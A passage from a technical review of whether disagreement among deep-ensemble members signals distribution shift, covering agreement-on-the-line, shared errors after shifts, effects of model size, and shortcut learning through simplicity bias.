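| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 57.19% | 57.97% |
| Average entropy of the members | 52.31% | 57.48% |
| Mutual information | 90.05% | 78.84% |

Mutual information, the only score in the table that isolates the differences between members, did far worse than the entropy of a single network. Diversity still tended to grow on wildlife, since a randomly chosen iNaturalist image had higher mutual information than a randomly chosen familiar one about 82% of the time. But the members were also very unsure about many of the unfamiliar images, which kept mutual information down on the images that were easiest to flag by other means. Meanwhile, the members disagreed sharply on some familiar images. A threshold high enough to let 95% of familiar images through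 also let through most of the wildlife.

Xia and Bouganis also repeated the comparison at equal confidence and found much the same as Abe and colleagues. For a given average entropy, mutual information was about as high on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. Photographs of textures were a mild exception. On these, the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes mutual information, outperformed the members' average entropy.

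The ensemble still beat the single network, and the paper gives a different reason for that. Each member's entropy is an imperfect detector of unfamiliar images, but the members make errors on different images, so averaging their entropies removes some of the errors. On this account, diversity helps even though it is a poor warning by itself. The best results came from averaging energy, a score computed from each network's raw outputs before they become probabilities. The averaged score missed 40.14% of iNaturalist images.

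ImageNet-O was the clear exception, where mutual information did best. Its images were chosen because they belong to no ImageNet category but a trained network still labelled them with confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that the ensemble members were individually more confident on these images, which left them room to differ. Disagreement may therefore be most useful where confidence scores fail to flag unfamiliar images. The selection probably exaggerates this, though, because images that made one network wrongly confident may not fool others in the same way.

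### Whether the comparison removes too much

Holding confidence fixed may remove part of the effect that the comparison is meant to measure. Unfamiliarity can lower each member's confidence and also increase disagreement between members. Matching a shifted image with a familiar one of equal uncertainty then selects an unusually hard familiar image, on which members also disagree. The two images may have equal variance even though unfamiliarity caused all the variance on the shifted image.

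How much this matters depends on what the operator wants to know. Raw disagreement shows whether five networks will give conflicting answers more often after a shift, and it does go up. But an operator deciding whether to use five networks as an alarm needs to know how much their disagreement adds to the uncertainty estimate from one network. Comparing disagreement at equal uncertainty measures this, and for these image classifiers it adds very little.

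Abe and colleagues show that an ideal method can pass their test. They fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps track of all the smooth curves compatible with its data, to 25 points between 0 and 5 and examined its predictions between −5 and 0. The plausible curves spread out much more in the unfamiliar range, even where the noise in the data was the same. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the noise is a fixed function of the input and doesn't depend on how close the training points are. Holding it fixed therefore can't remove any of the effect of unfamiliarity, whereas a neural network's uncertainty does respond to a shift. The Gaussian process also predicts a number rather than a class, and its spread has no upper limit.

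The ceiling cannot explain why the curves match, either. It forces variance down only when members are very unsure, but the curves were also close together where average uncertainty was low and the members had plenty of room to differ.

The match at low uncertainty implies that ensemble members share more errors after a shift. Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy falls further than confidence as corruption gets worse, so a network is wrong more often at a given confidence than before. If the members disagree no more often at that confidence, they must share most of the extra errors. Suppose that, on images where two networks are highly confident, each errs on 5% and they disagree on 5%. After a shift, each errs on 20% and they still disagree on 5%. Both networks were wrong on at most 5% of these images before the shift and are now wrong on at least 17.5%, the error rate minus half the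 disagreement rate. The numbers are invented, and Abe and colleagues matched variance rather than the disagreement rate, but the two findings together still imply an increase in shared errors.

### One larger network instead of several

To find out what the variance between members measures, Abe and colleagues next compared an ensemble that averaged four ResNet-18 networks with a single network of similar design whose layers were four times as wide. The ensemble and the wider network were almost equally accurate, at 94.26% and 94.28% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% and 86.26% on CIFAR-10.1. For each image, the researchers then calculated how much each model improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18.

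The ensemble and the large network improved largely on the same images, with a correlation between their gains of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. A second pairing, with a different ensemble and CINIC-10 as the shifted data, gave similar results. As a check, the ensemble's gains were also compared with those of another ensemble, and the large network's with those of another single network. Statistical tests found no difference between these pairings and the original one.

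The variance between members equals the reduction in Brier score from averaging their predictions. (The paper's main text gives this relation with the sign reversed, but the derivation in its appendix is correct.) The correlations suggest that variance also predicts the gain from extra capacity. If so, high variance indicates that a bigger network would handle the image better, whether or not the image is unfamiliar.

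Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, dispute part of this. They trained 3,000 networks, 100 for each combination of two architectures, five widths and three image datasets, and tested them in-distribution. They argue that ensembles and larger networks improve by different routes, even if their gains correlate. For networks that are certain of every answer, they prove that

expected Brier score with M members = score with unlimited members + average variance / M

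Adding members shrinks only the last term and leaves each network unchanged. Widening the networks changes their predictions and raises the average probability they give to the right label. Correlated gains are compatible with either account, so the correlation alone can't establish that an ensemble is effectively a large network.

Their analysis also suggests why diversity might first grow and then shrink as a shift becomes more severe. If a share *q* of such networks gets an image right, the variance in the probability they give to the right label is *q*(1 − *q*). That is 0.09 when 90% are right, 0.25 when half are, and 0.09 when only 10% are. A mild shift that makes the networks disagree on images they used to get right should raise this variance, while a severe one that leaves nearly every network wrong should lower it. The formula treats all wrong labels alike, so it would not measure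 any variety among them.

### Effective robustness

A larger network could match an ensemble on in-distribution data and still be less accurate after a shift. To check whether this happens, Abe and colleagues used an idea from Taori and colleagues (2020). Across many networks, in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy on a given shifted dataset well, roughly along a line. A model has effective robustness if its shifted accuracy is higher than this line predicts. An ensemble could beat each of its members on shifted data and still have no effective robustness, if its better in-distribution accuracy accounts for the gain.

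They found this when they compared ensembles with single networks drawn from 137 CIFAR-10 networks of 32 architectures, 78 ImageNet networks, and the ones they had trained themselves. On CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, the ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. On ImageNetV2, in-distribution error explained more than 99% of the variation in shifted error for both single networks and ensembles. Under the strongest corruptions, the single networks scattered away from a straight line, but the ensembles scattered over the same region.

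Mixed ensembles did no better. Abe and colleagues grouped the available networks by in-distribution accuracy and drew four at random from the same group, so the members had similar accuracy but could differ in architecture and training procedure. These ensembles also fell on the line, as did methods that simulate an ensemble inside one network. Because the mixtures were random, members chosen to complement one another might still help.

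The pattern held for scores that use probabilities, including the Brier score. The results for calibration were less clear. Ensembles showed some effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1 when measured by expected calibration error, but a single network's in-distribution calibration error hardly predicts its calibration error after a shift, so there is no reliable line to compare the ensembles against. Their advantage disappeared under a related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

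This is consistent with the calibration results of Ovadia and colleagues, who compared ensembles with single networks like the ensembles' own members. An ensemble has no evident advantage over a single network that was equally good to begin with. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a dependable way to improve a model, because a single network of the same quality can be hard to train.

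### Whether larger members differ less

If variance measures what extra capacity would change, it should be lower among members that already have ample capacity. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of this for random-feature models, which resemble neural networks whose hidden layer keeps its random starting weights while training adjusts only the last layer. The proof covers models that have more features than training examples and can therefore fit the training data exactly.

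They show that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared difference between a member and the infinitely wide model. This holds for any input, including shifted data. In their experiments with neural networks predicting house prices, ensembles also performed about as well as larger single networks with the same total number of weights.

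In a special case, where the features follow a bell curve, the variance has a simple form:

variance at an input = distance term × constant / (*D* − *N* − 1)

Here *D* is the number of features and *N* the number of training examples. The distance term is zero at the training points and larger at inputs far from the training data. With 100 training examples, going from 201 features to 1,101 cuts the variance to a tenth everywhere. Diversity shrinks as the models grow, but its ratio between unfamiliar and familiar inputs stays the same, so it would still work as a warning. With more realistic features, however, Dern and colleagues show that the variance can differ substantially from the distance term, so it need not be highest at the inputs farthest from the training data.

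Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, studied another kind of large member, one that is itself an ensemble. An average of twelve independent networks has a twelfth of the variance of a single network, so two such averages nearly agree. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them in several ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. On SVHN's house numbers, the mutual information between groups collapsed as the groups grew, and it slowly became worse at separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

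Every grouping used the same 24 networks, so their total mutual information stayed the same. That total is the mutual information between groups plus the average within groups. Regrouping therefore only moved differences into the groups, where comparing group outputs can't detect them. Kirsch proposes that a wide network may likewise average over many internal parts that differ. Among ten-network ensembles trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, those with wider networks had lower mutual information on digits and on pictures of clothing, but about the same accuracy.

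Kirsch then extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network, and their mutual information came close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. This fits the proposal but, as Kirsch says, doesn't prove it. The loss of diversity didn't harm detection in this case. Mutual information separated clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks, because detection depends on how images rank against one another, not on the absolute level of mutual information.

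*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) did find harm in experiments that varied both the width of the networks and the amount of training data. Each ensemble had ten simple networks with two hidden layers. On MNIST, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, although in theory more weights should allow more ways to fit the same data, and hence more disagreement. Mutual information remained higher on clothing than on digits, but the gap narrowed.

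On CIFAR-10, the gap reversed for wide networks with little training data and for narrow networks with a lot of it. In both cases, the members differed less on house numbers than on CIFAR-10's own test images, so diversity fell under the shift, and mutual information was worse than guessing at telling the two apart. Wide networks with plenty of data still detected house numbers well, so width alone didn't cause the failure. Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause open. Training for a fixed number of passes may have contributed, because networks with little data also took few training steps and may have remained too unsure to differ much.

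Some of the decline with size has a firm mathematical basis, at least in-distribution. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use the fact that the average of two networks with *n* units each is itself a network with 2*n* units. If both networks are about as good as any network of their size can be, their average can't beat the best network of twice the size, and this limits how far apart they can be:

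mean squared difference ≤ 4 × (best error at size *n* − best error at size 2*n*)

If doubling a network's size would cut its squared error from 0.10 to 0.09, two such networks differ by at most 0.04 on average. This limit shrinks as doubling the size helps less, even if the networks' error remains high. It holds only for data from the same source as the training data. After a shift, neither network is guaranteed to be close to the best for its size, and the two can differ by more than the limit.

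Disagreement depends on training settings as well as size. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses simplified models and finds two regimes. Where the training objective fully determines the predictor, disagreement vanishes with enough training, even if the data leave the answer uncertain. Where it doesn't, disagreement reflects the members' random starting values, and doubling the scale of those values quadruples the variance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to ensembles. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble's mutual information tracked a separate estimate of the uncertainty due to random training, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Random training also contributed more uncertainty than the chance selection of training examples. An ensemble can thus measure the effect of its seeds accurately and still miss any error that all seeds produce.

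Architecture can also suppress diversity. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks for data such as molecules and road maps. These networks repeatedly blend each point's features with those of its neighbours. On classification tasks, an ensemble gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with around 20% more in well-known image experiments. The ensemble's members had converged on very similar predictions. The gains were as small or smaller on two datasets with deliberately shifted test data. Vieira and colleagues link this to the blending, which smooths out differences between neighbouring points and so limits how much the members can vary.

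The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still lists two of these problems as open: how ensemble diversity relates to calibration under shift, and how to counteract the loss of disagreement in large models without the compute of a full ensemble.

For language models, spread seems to decline gradually with model size. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared pairs and groups of models on recent web text, using several public families and their own small models. Some members differed only in seed, others in training data or architecture. The researchers measured spread as the members' average prediction loss minus the ensemble's loss. This spread fell as a power of model size, with exponents between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a tenfold increase in size reduced it by roughly 17% to 37%.

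As models grew, the error that remained after averaging, which includes mistakes the members share, fell faster than the spread between members. In one family whose members differed only in seed, a tenfold increase in size cut the spread by about 31% and the remaining avoidable error by about 42%. Larger models therefore disagreed less in absolute terms, but their disagreement accounted for a growing share of their avoidable error. This is more hopeful than a collapse, although it concerns average loss on text and doesn't measure how often two models fail together.

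Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested one model family on specialised material, including chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs. Spread was higher there than on ordinary web text and still declined as the models got larger. This comparison uses raw spread, so some of the increase may again come from the models predicting the next word with less confidence.

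## Agreement between networks falls in step with accuracy

Abe and colleagues compared images on which the ensemble members were equally unsure. Without that adjustment, the disagreement rate grows under many shifts at nearly the same pace as the error rate. The relation is regular enough that researchers use it to estimate a network's error on new data without labels. But ensembles with the same error and disagreement rates can have members that fail together at quite different rates.

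### Two runs disagree about as often as each one errs

If two networks each misclassify a share *e* of test images, the share on which they disagree can range from zero, if they give the same wrong answers, to 2*e*, if they never err on the same image. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal reported that networks trained on separate samples of data disagree on a share close to *e*. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same for networks that share their training data and differ only in seed. They had expected shared data to make the networks agree much more.

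Networks trained on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights erred on 33.7% of test images and disagreed on 30.7%. Networks that also had separate training data erred on 33.6% and disagreed on 34.8%. The match was looser on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where networks with the same data erred on 68.1% and disagreed on 59.5%. It was looser still on ImageNet, where the networks of D'Amour and colleagues disagreed only about two-thirds as often as they erred. Sharing data seems to reduce disagreement, though less than one might guess.

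Many images have more disagreement than error and many have less, but these differences roughly cancel out across the dataset. This rules out the simple explanation that every image is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess at random, because error and disagreement would then match on each image separately.

### The calibration condition

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the votes of many such networks are calibrated, the rate at which two networks disagree equals their error rate, on average over training runs. With only two labels, "cat" and "dog", two runs picked at random disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the images that 90% of runs would label "cat". If the votes are calibrated, 90% of these images show cats. An average run mislabels 10% of the cats and 90% of the dogs, so its error rate on these images is also 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. For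 any vote share *q*, both rates equal 2*q*(1 − *q*), so they also match over the whole test set.

The proof holds even if the test data differ from the training data, as long as the votes are calibrated on the test data, which they may not be after a shift. Suppose only 70% of the images with a 90% vote for "cat" show cats. Two runs still disagree on 18% of these images, but each is now wrong on 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 34%. Both are wrong on 25%, up from 9% with calibrated votes.

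Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration condition is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires correct labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in their final version. Without labels, one has to assume that calibration carries over from familiar data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even in-distribution, and it was worse overall on the shifted dataset CINIC-10. The guarantee is therefore weakest on shifted data and on images where the networks disagree, which is where an operator would most want to use it.

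In the same experiment, error still rose almost linearly with disagreement on both datasets. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the relation is real but that calibration doesn't explain it.

They also point out that the disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty. The chance that two random runs disagree on an image is one minus the sum of the squared vote shares, which is Abe and colleagues' uncertainty score applied to votes. An ambiguous image can split the votes as easily as an unfamiliar one, so a rise in disagreement doesn't by itself show whether the images are ambiguous or unfamiliar.

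### From photographs to cartoons

Jiang and colleagues used PACS, which shows the same seven classes as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, to test the equality under shift. They trained networks on one style and tested them on all four. The networks below started from a shared pretrained network and differed in seed. The last column is the error rate minus the disagreement rate, which is the minimum share of images on which two members give the same wrong answer.

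| Trained on → tested on | Error | Disagreement | Same wrong answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs → photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Cartoons → art | 25.6% | 25.3% | 0.2% |
| Art → sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% | 2.3% |
| Sketches → photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Photographs → cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% | 46.2% |
| Photographs → sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% | 46.8% |

For many pairs of styles, the disagreement rate is close to the error rate. But networks trained on photographs disagreed on only a fifth of the cartoons and gave the same wrong answer on nearly half of them or more. Using the disagreement rate as an estimate of the error rate would have predicted about 79% accuracy, when the actual accuracy was 33%. This result is consistent with the calibration theorem, which caps the gap between the two rates at the calibration error. Two rates can never differ by more than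 1, and the calibration error for cartoons was 1.07, so the cap is uninformative here.

The shared pretraining can't be the whole cause, since networks trained from scratch on photographs erred on 78.2% of sketches but disagreed on only 23.9%. For pretrained networks, disagreement was slightly higher than error in all four in-distribution tests but lower in 11 of the 12 shifted tests, though often only slightly.

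### The same line for accuracy and agreement

The next question was whether disagreement and error change together, even if they are not equal. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) had trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy in-distribution. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a line, whatever the architecture, training time or amount of data. Older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests (which combine many decision trees) fell on the same line as neural networks.

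The lines are straightest after a probit transform. The probit of a share is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where raw percentages bunch up. The line is then

probit(rate after the shift) = slope × probit(rate before the shift) + intercept

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the agreement rate of pairs of networks also follows such a line, and nearly the same one. They used more than 150 networks for most shifts (including 467 for CIFAR-10 and 161 for satellite images) and about 50 for ImageNet. They paired networks at random, so the two members often had different architectures. In the table, R² is the share of the variation that the line explains.

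| Shifted data | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | R²: accuracy | R²: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
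| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

For the six shifts with a strong fit, Baek and colleagues checked whether the slopes differ by refitting both lines to 1,000 random subsets of ten networks each. Only CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected test set, showed a clear difference. With only ten networks per subset, the test could easily miss small differences, and it doesn't cover the intercepts.

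The result goes further than the near-equality of disagreement and error found by Jiang and colleagues, because two networks with different architectures need not disagree as often as they err. Baek and colleagues compared several ways of predicting accuracy without labels. Across eight shifts where the lines hold, taking a pair's agreement rate as its accuracy was off by 2.6 to 9.0 percentage points on average. Their own method fits the agreement line, which needs no labels, and uses it to predict each network's accuracy under shift from its known in-distribution accuracy. A refinement that also uses each network's agreement rates was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points. Even copies of one network saved at different points in training gave a usable line, although they are much more alike than separate runs.

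Baek and colleagues found this pattern even among pairs of poor networks. If the networks were nearly perfect, part of it would be trivial, since agreement with a perfect classifier is the same as accuracy.

### From 5% to about 12%

Take a pair of networks that agrees on 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The probit of 95% is 1.645. With the CIFAR-10.1 fit, the new value is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts back to 88.6% agreement. For a network that is 95% accurate, the accuracy fit gives 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169, or 87.9%. The same calculation for the other CIFAR-10 shifts in the table gives:

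| Shift | Error rises from 5% to | Disagreement rises from 5% to |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 16.4% | 12.4% |
| Fog | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Snow | 16.7% | 16.0% |

Disagreement grows almost as much as error, though slightly less in every row, so diversity does increase by this measure. The agreement line also lies a little above the accuracy line for ImageNetV2 and the satellite images. The gaps are small and most could be chance, but they are in the same direction as in the shifted tests on PACS. On CIFAR-10.2, where the difference is clearest, two such networks would give the same wrong answer on at least 4% of the images.

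### Matching rates and shared errors

If two ensemble members disagree about as often as each one errs, their errors can't be independent when the error rate is below 50%. The share of images that both members get wrong is at least the error rate minus half the disagreement rate, so if both rates equal *e*, that share is at least *e*/2. If the errors were independent, it would be only *e*². At a 20% error rate, both members are wrong on at least 10% of images, compared with 4% under independence.

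In the CIFAR-10.1 example, when a pair has 5% error and 5% disagreement on ordinary images, both networks are wrong on between 2.5% and 5% of them. On the new images, both are wrong on at least 12.1 − 5.7 = 6.4%, more than four times the 1.5% expected if their errors were independent. Joint failure therefore increases wherever in the 2.5% to 5% range it started. The lowest possible correlation between their errors barely changes, from 0.47 to 0.46.

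### Where the lines fail

On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The range stayed wide after they averaged ten runs of each model, so random variation between seeds doesn't explain it. Strong data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) narrowed the range but didn't eliminate it. With only two possible labels, a network that is right on 95% of slides and one that is right on 50% must disagree on at least 45%, so high disagreement here can come from the gap in accuracy alone.

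The results on iWildCam, a dataset of camera-trap photographs, are less clear-cut. Miller and colleagues found one line for pretrained networks, with an R² of 0.881, and a different, much looser one for networks trained from scratch. Baek and colleagues got weak fits for both accuracy and agreement, with very different slopes of 0.700 for accuracy and 0.411 for agreement. Their label-free predictions missed by about five points on these two datasets.

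Synthetic noise can also scatter points away from the line. In a simple theory by Miller and colleagues, the line appears if the shift rescales the data without changing how pixels vary together. They found that points fell closer to the line when noise imitated the correlations between pixels in real images than when it varied independently from pixel to pixel. Baek and colleagues repeated the test for agreement and got the same result.

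Baek and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the linear trends in accuracy and agreement tend to break down together. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an operator can plot it first and trust the accuracy line only if the agreement plot is straight.

The agreement line also seems to match the accuracy line only for neural networks. Random forests, nearest neighbours and other classical models fall on the common accuracy line, but when Baek and colleagues paired models from the same classical family, the slope and intercept for agreement differed from those for accuracy. Random-feature models came close to matching on some shifts, such as CIFAR-10.2. The accuracy line therefore doesn't guarantee a matching agreement line. Something about how neural networks distribute their errors must contribute, but Baek and colleagues leave open what it is.

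### What the members share

Random-feature models are also the setting for the most detailed theory. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, studied models that predict a number, trained on bell-curve-shaped data, and defined disagreement as the average squared difference between two models' predictions. They distinguish three cases by what the two models have in common:

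- **Independent disagreement:** the models have different random weights and separate training samples.
- **Shared-sample disagreement:** they have different random weights but the same training sample, much like the members of a deep ensemble.
- **Shared-weight disagreement:** they have the same random weights but separate training samples.

The line in this theory connects models of different widths. If the models have more features than training examples, and training doesn't penalize large weights, then independent and shared-sample disagreement each follow an exact line. Shared-sample pairs differ only in their random weights. The effect of those weights shrinks as the models get wider, by the same factor on familiar and shifted data, so disagreement after the shift is a fixed multiple of disagreement before it. Training on separate samples adds disagreement that doesn't depend on width,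 which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

Disagreement between models that share weights does not follow a line. Width affects it through two terms, and the balance between them differs on familiar and shifted data, so no single slope fits all widths. The line also disappears for models with fewer features than training examples. With a penalty on large weights, which is common in practice, the line remains approximately.

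Where the lines exist, error and disagreement have the same slope, as Baek and colleagues observed, but their intercepts can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slope is 1.5, the intercept is zero for shared-sample disagreement and 0.20 for squared error, and a model starts with a disagreement of 0.10 and an error of 0.30. After the shift, disagreement has grown by half, to 0.15, while error has more than doubled, to 0.65. In very wide models, shared-sample disagreement vanishes, in line with the results of Dern and colleagues on large members, but any error that comes from the shared training data remains.

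Lee and colleagues also ran random-feature models on real images, with 1,000 training examples and between 3,000 and 49,000 features. Shared-sample disagreement followed a line on corrupted CIFAR-10, on a corrupted small version of ImageNet and on Camelyon17. Error did not clearly follow a line, especially on the last two. They attribute this to a change in the relation between images and labels, which can't affect disagreement because disagreement depends only on the images.

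This is a counterexample to the check that Baek and colleagues propose, because the agreement plot is straight while the accuracy plot is scattered. It comes from simple models of a single family that differ only in width. The trained networks of Baek and colleagues did scatter on Camelyon17, so the check may still work for such networks. It can't work for every shift, though. If someone relabelled a test set without changing the images, every agreement rate would stay the same while accuracy changed. The slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's experiment was close to this case, and error rose while disagreement fell.

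### Looking for disagreement on purpose

More recent work is more cautious about using disagreement between ordinary networks to estimate error. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that label-free estimates, including those based on agreement lines, are close on average but often too optimistic, especially under large shifts. Their experiments don't include the agreement-line method, but they test four others, based mostly on a network's confidence. Among classifiers trained without domain-adversarial methods (which make familiar and new data look alike to the network), these four overestimated accuracy in 71% to 90% of cases, compared with about half for an unbiased estimate.

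Mishra and Liu's remedy builds on a 2023 method by Rosenfeld and Garg, who train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. Adding the increase in disagreement between the familiar and new data to the known error on the familiar data gives a ceiling on the new error. The ceiling holds if the correct labels differ from the first classifier's answers no more than the critic's answers do. Mishra and Liu change the training so that it doesn't favor disagreement on new inputs that resemble familiar ones. In one version, the ceiling held in 93% of cases and differed from the true error by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 99% and 15 points for the original method.

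The ceilings are mostly pessimistic, meaning a critic can usually disagree with a classifier more often than the classifier is wrong. But on PACS, ordinary pairs of independently trained networks disagreed less often than they erred in nearly every shifted test, even though training would have permitted far more disagreement.

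## When every member learns the same shortcut

Independently trained networks disagree much less than they could, partly because training tends to lead them to the same features. This does no harm while those features keep predicting the label. But if the networks all rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not after a shift, they will give the same wrong answers to the same images. The clearest demonstrations come from datasets in which researchers plant two features that each predict the label, then separate them to see which one the networks used.

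### Digits joined to cars and trucks

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked pairs of small images. One class has a handwritten zero from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 car, and the other has a one above a truck. A network can learn to label these images from the digit alone, or almost as well from the vehicle alone. GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had no digits to use.

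The researchers trained networks on 50,000 joined images, then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of a randomly chosen image, so that this half no longer carried any information about the label. All four architectures still scored a perfect 1.00 when the vehicle half was replaced, but scored between 0.50 and 0.53 when the digit half was replaced, where 0.50 is guessing. Other choices of digits and CIFAR-10 classes gave the same result.

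The networks' confidence did not reveal the shortcut either. Randomizing the vehicles left their raw outputs essentially unchanged, so they labeled a zero above a truck "car" as confidently as a zero above a car. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the same problem for methods that use a model's uncertainty to decide which images people should label, since a model that has learned a shortcut can be most confident on images it gets wrong.

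Shah and colleagues didn't report an ensemble on these images, but we can estimate from their figures how one would behave. Once the digits are random, half of the images carry the misleading digit. Networks that follow only the digit get all of these wrong and the rest right. Their error rate and joint failure rate are both about 50%, their disagreement rate is close to zero, and their error correlation is (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 1, so an ensemble of ten would be no more accurate than a single network. If one member instead used only the vehicle and misclassified 4.6% of images regardless of the digit, it would disagree with a digit-based member on half of the images, and both would be wrong on about 2.3%.

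Both features are consistent with the training labels, so this task is underspecified in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, yet the networks all learned the same one.

### Why different starting weights did not help

Shah and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs one piece if high values mean one class and low values the other, and four if the classes alternate in five bands. In artificial data with one threshold feature and 249 banded features, each perfectly predictive, networks relied only on the threshold feature. When the researchers removed it, networks learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy, so they had been large enough and had enough data to learn the bands before.

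Making the starting weights ten times larger or smaller changed nothing. The researchers also started training from a blend of random weights and the weights of a network that already used the bands, which is a much bigger change than a different seed. When random weights made up at least half of the blend, the trained network still relied only on the threshold feature.

Ensemble members may all learn the same shortcut because it is the quickest feature to learn. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that networks favoured a low-level cue over a more abstract one when both were always present, and that the abstract cue took by far the most passes through the data to learn. The paper suggests that training settles on the good solution it can reach soonest. If the same feature is quickest to learn from almost any starting weights, every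 seed will end up using it.

### When seeds split between features

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two artificial datasets, using in-distribution data. In one dataset, the threshold feature was uninformative for half of the examples, so a network that used only this feature could reach 75% accuracy at best. The banded features were perfectly predictive, but every network still relied on the threshold feature and misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%.

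The other dataset had only banded features, all equally simple and predictive. Networks with different seeds relied on different features. Because the training set was small, each network again reached only about 75% accuracy, but averaging five networks improved accuracy by about 15%, and averaging ten by about 20%.

Allen-Zhu and Li describe a similar condition in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020). They prove that averaging independently trained networks improves test accuracy when the data have a "multi-view" structure. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) explains that, under this hypothesis, an ensemble learns more features than a single network.

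The evidence therefore suggests that members share a shortcut when one feature is much easier to learn than the rest, and can rely on different features when several are about equally easy. But equal ease doesn't guarantee that they will differ. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained separate networks on a simple task with three usable features. Each network used a roughly equal mix of all three, so the members were still alike, although none depended on a single feature.

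Results differ on whether networks still rely on the easy feature alone when it is unreliable. The 2019 experiment found that networks began to use the abstract cue as well once the low-level cue contained false patterns. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the threshold feature allowed 95% accuracy and the bands allowed 100%, but networks stayed at about 95% even with the best of 180 combinations of training settings. The type of noise may explain the difference, since the noisy examples in Shah and colleagues' data had values close to the threshold rather than values that clearly indicated the wrong class.

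Natural images may also produce less extreme results. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that researchers have shown extreme simplicity bias on partly synthetic data, where features are relatively easy to define. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three very different architectures on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and found a consistent order in which the networks relied on them. Colour was a strong cue in pictures of simple shapes. In photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and age, but no cue dominated completely.

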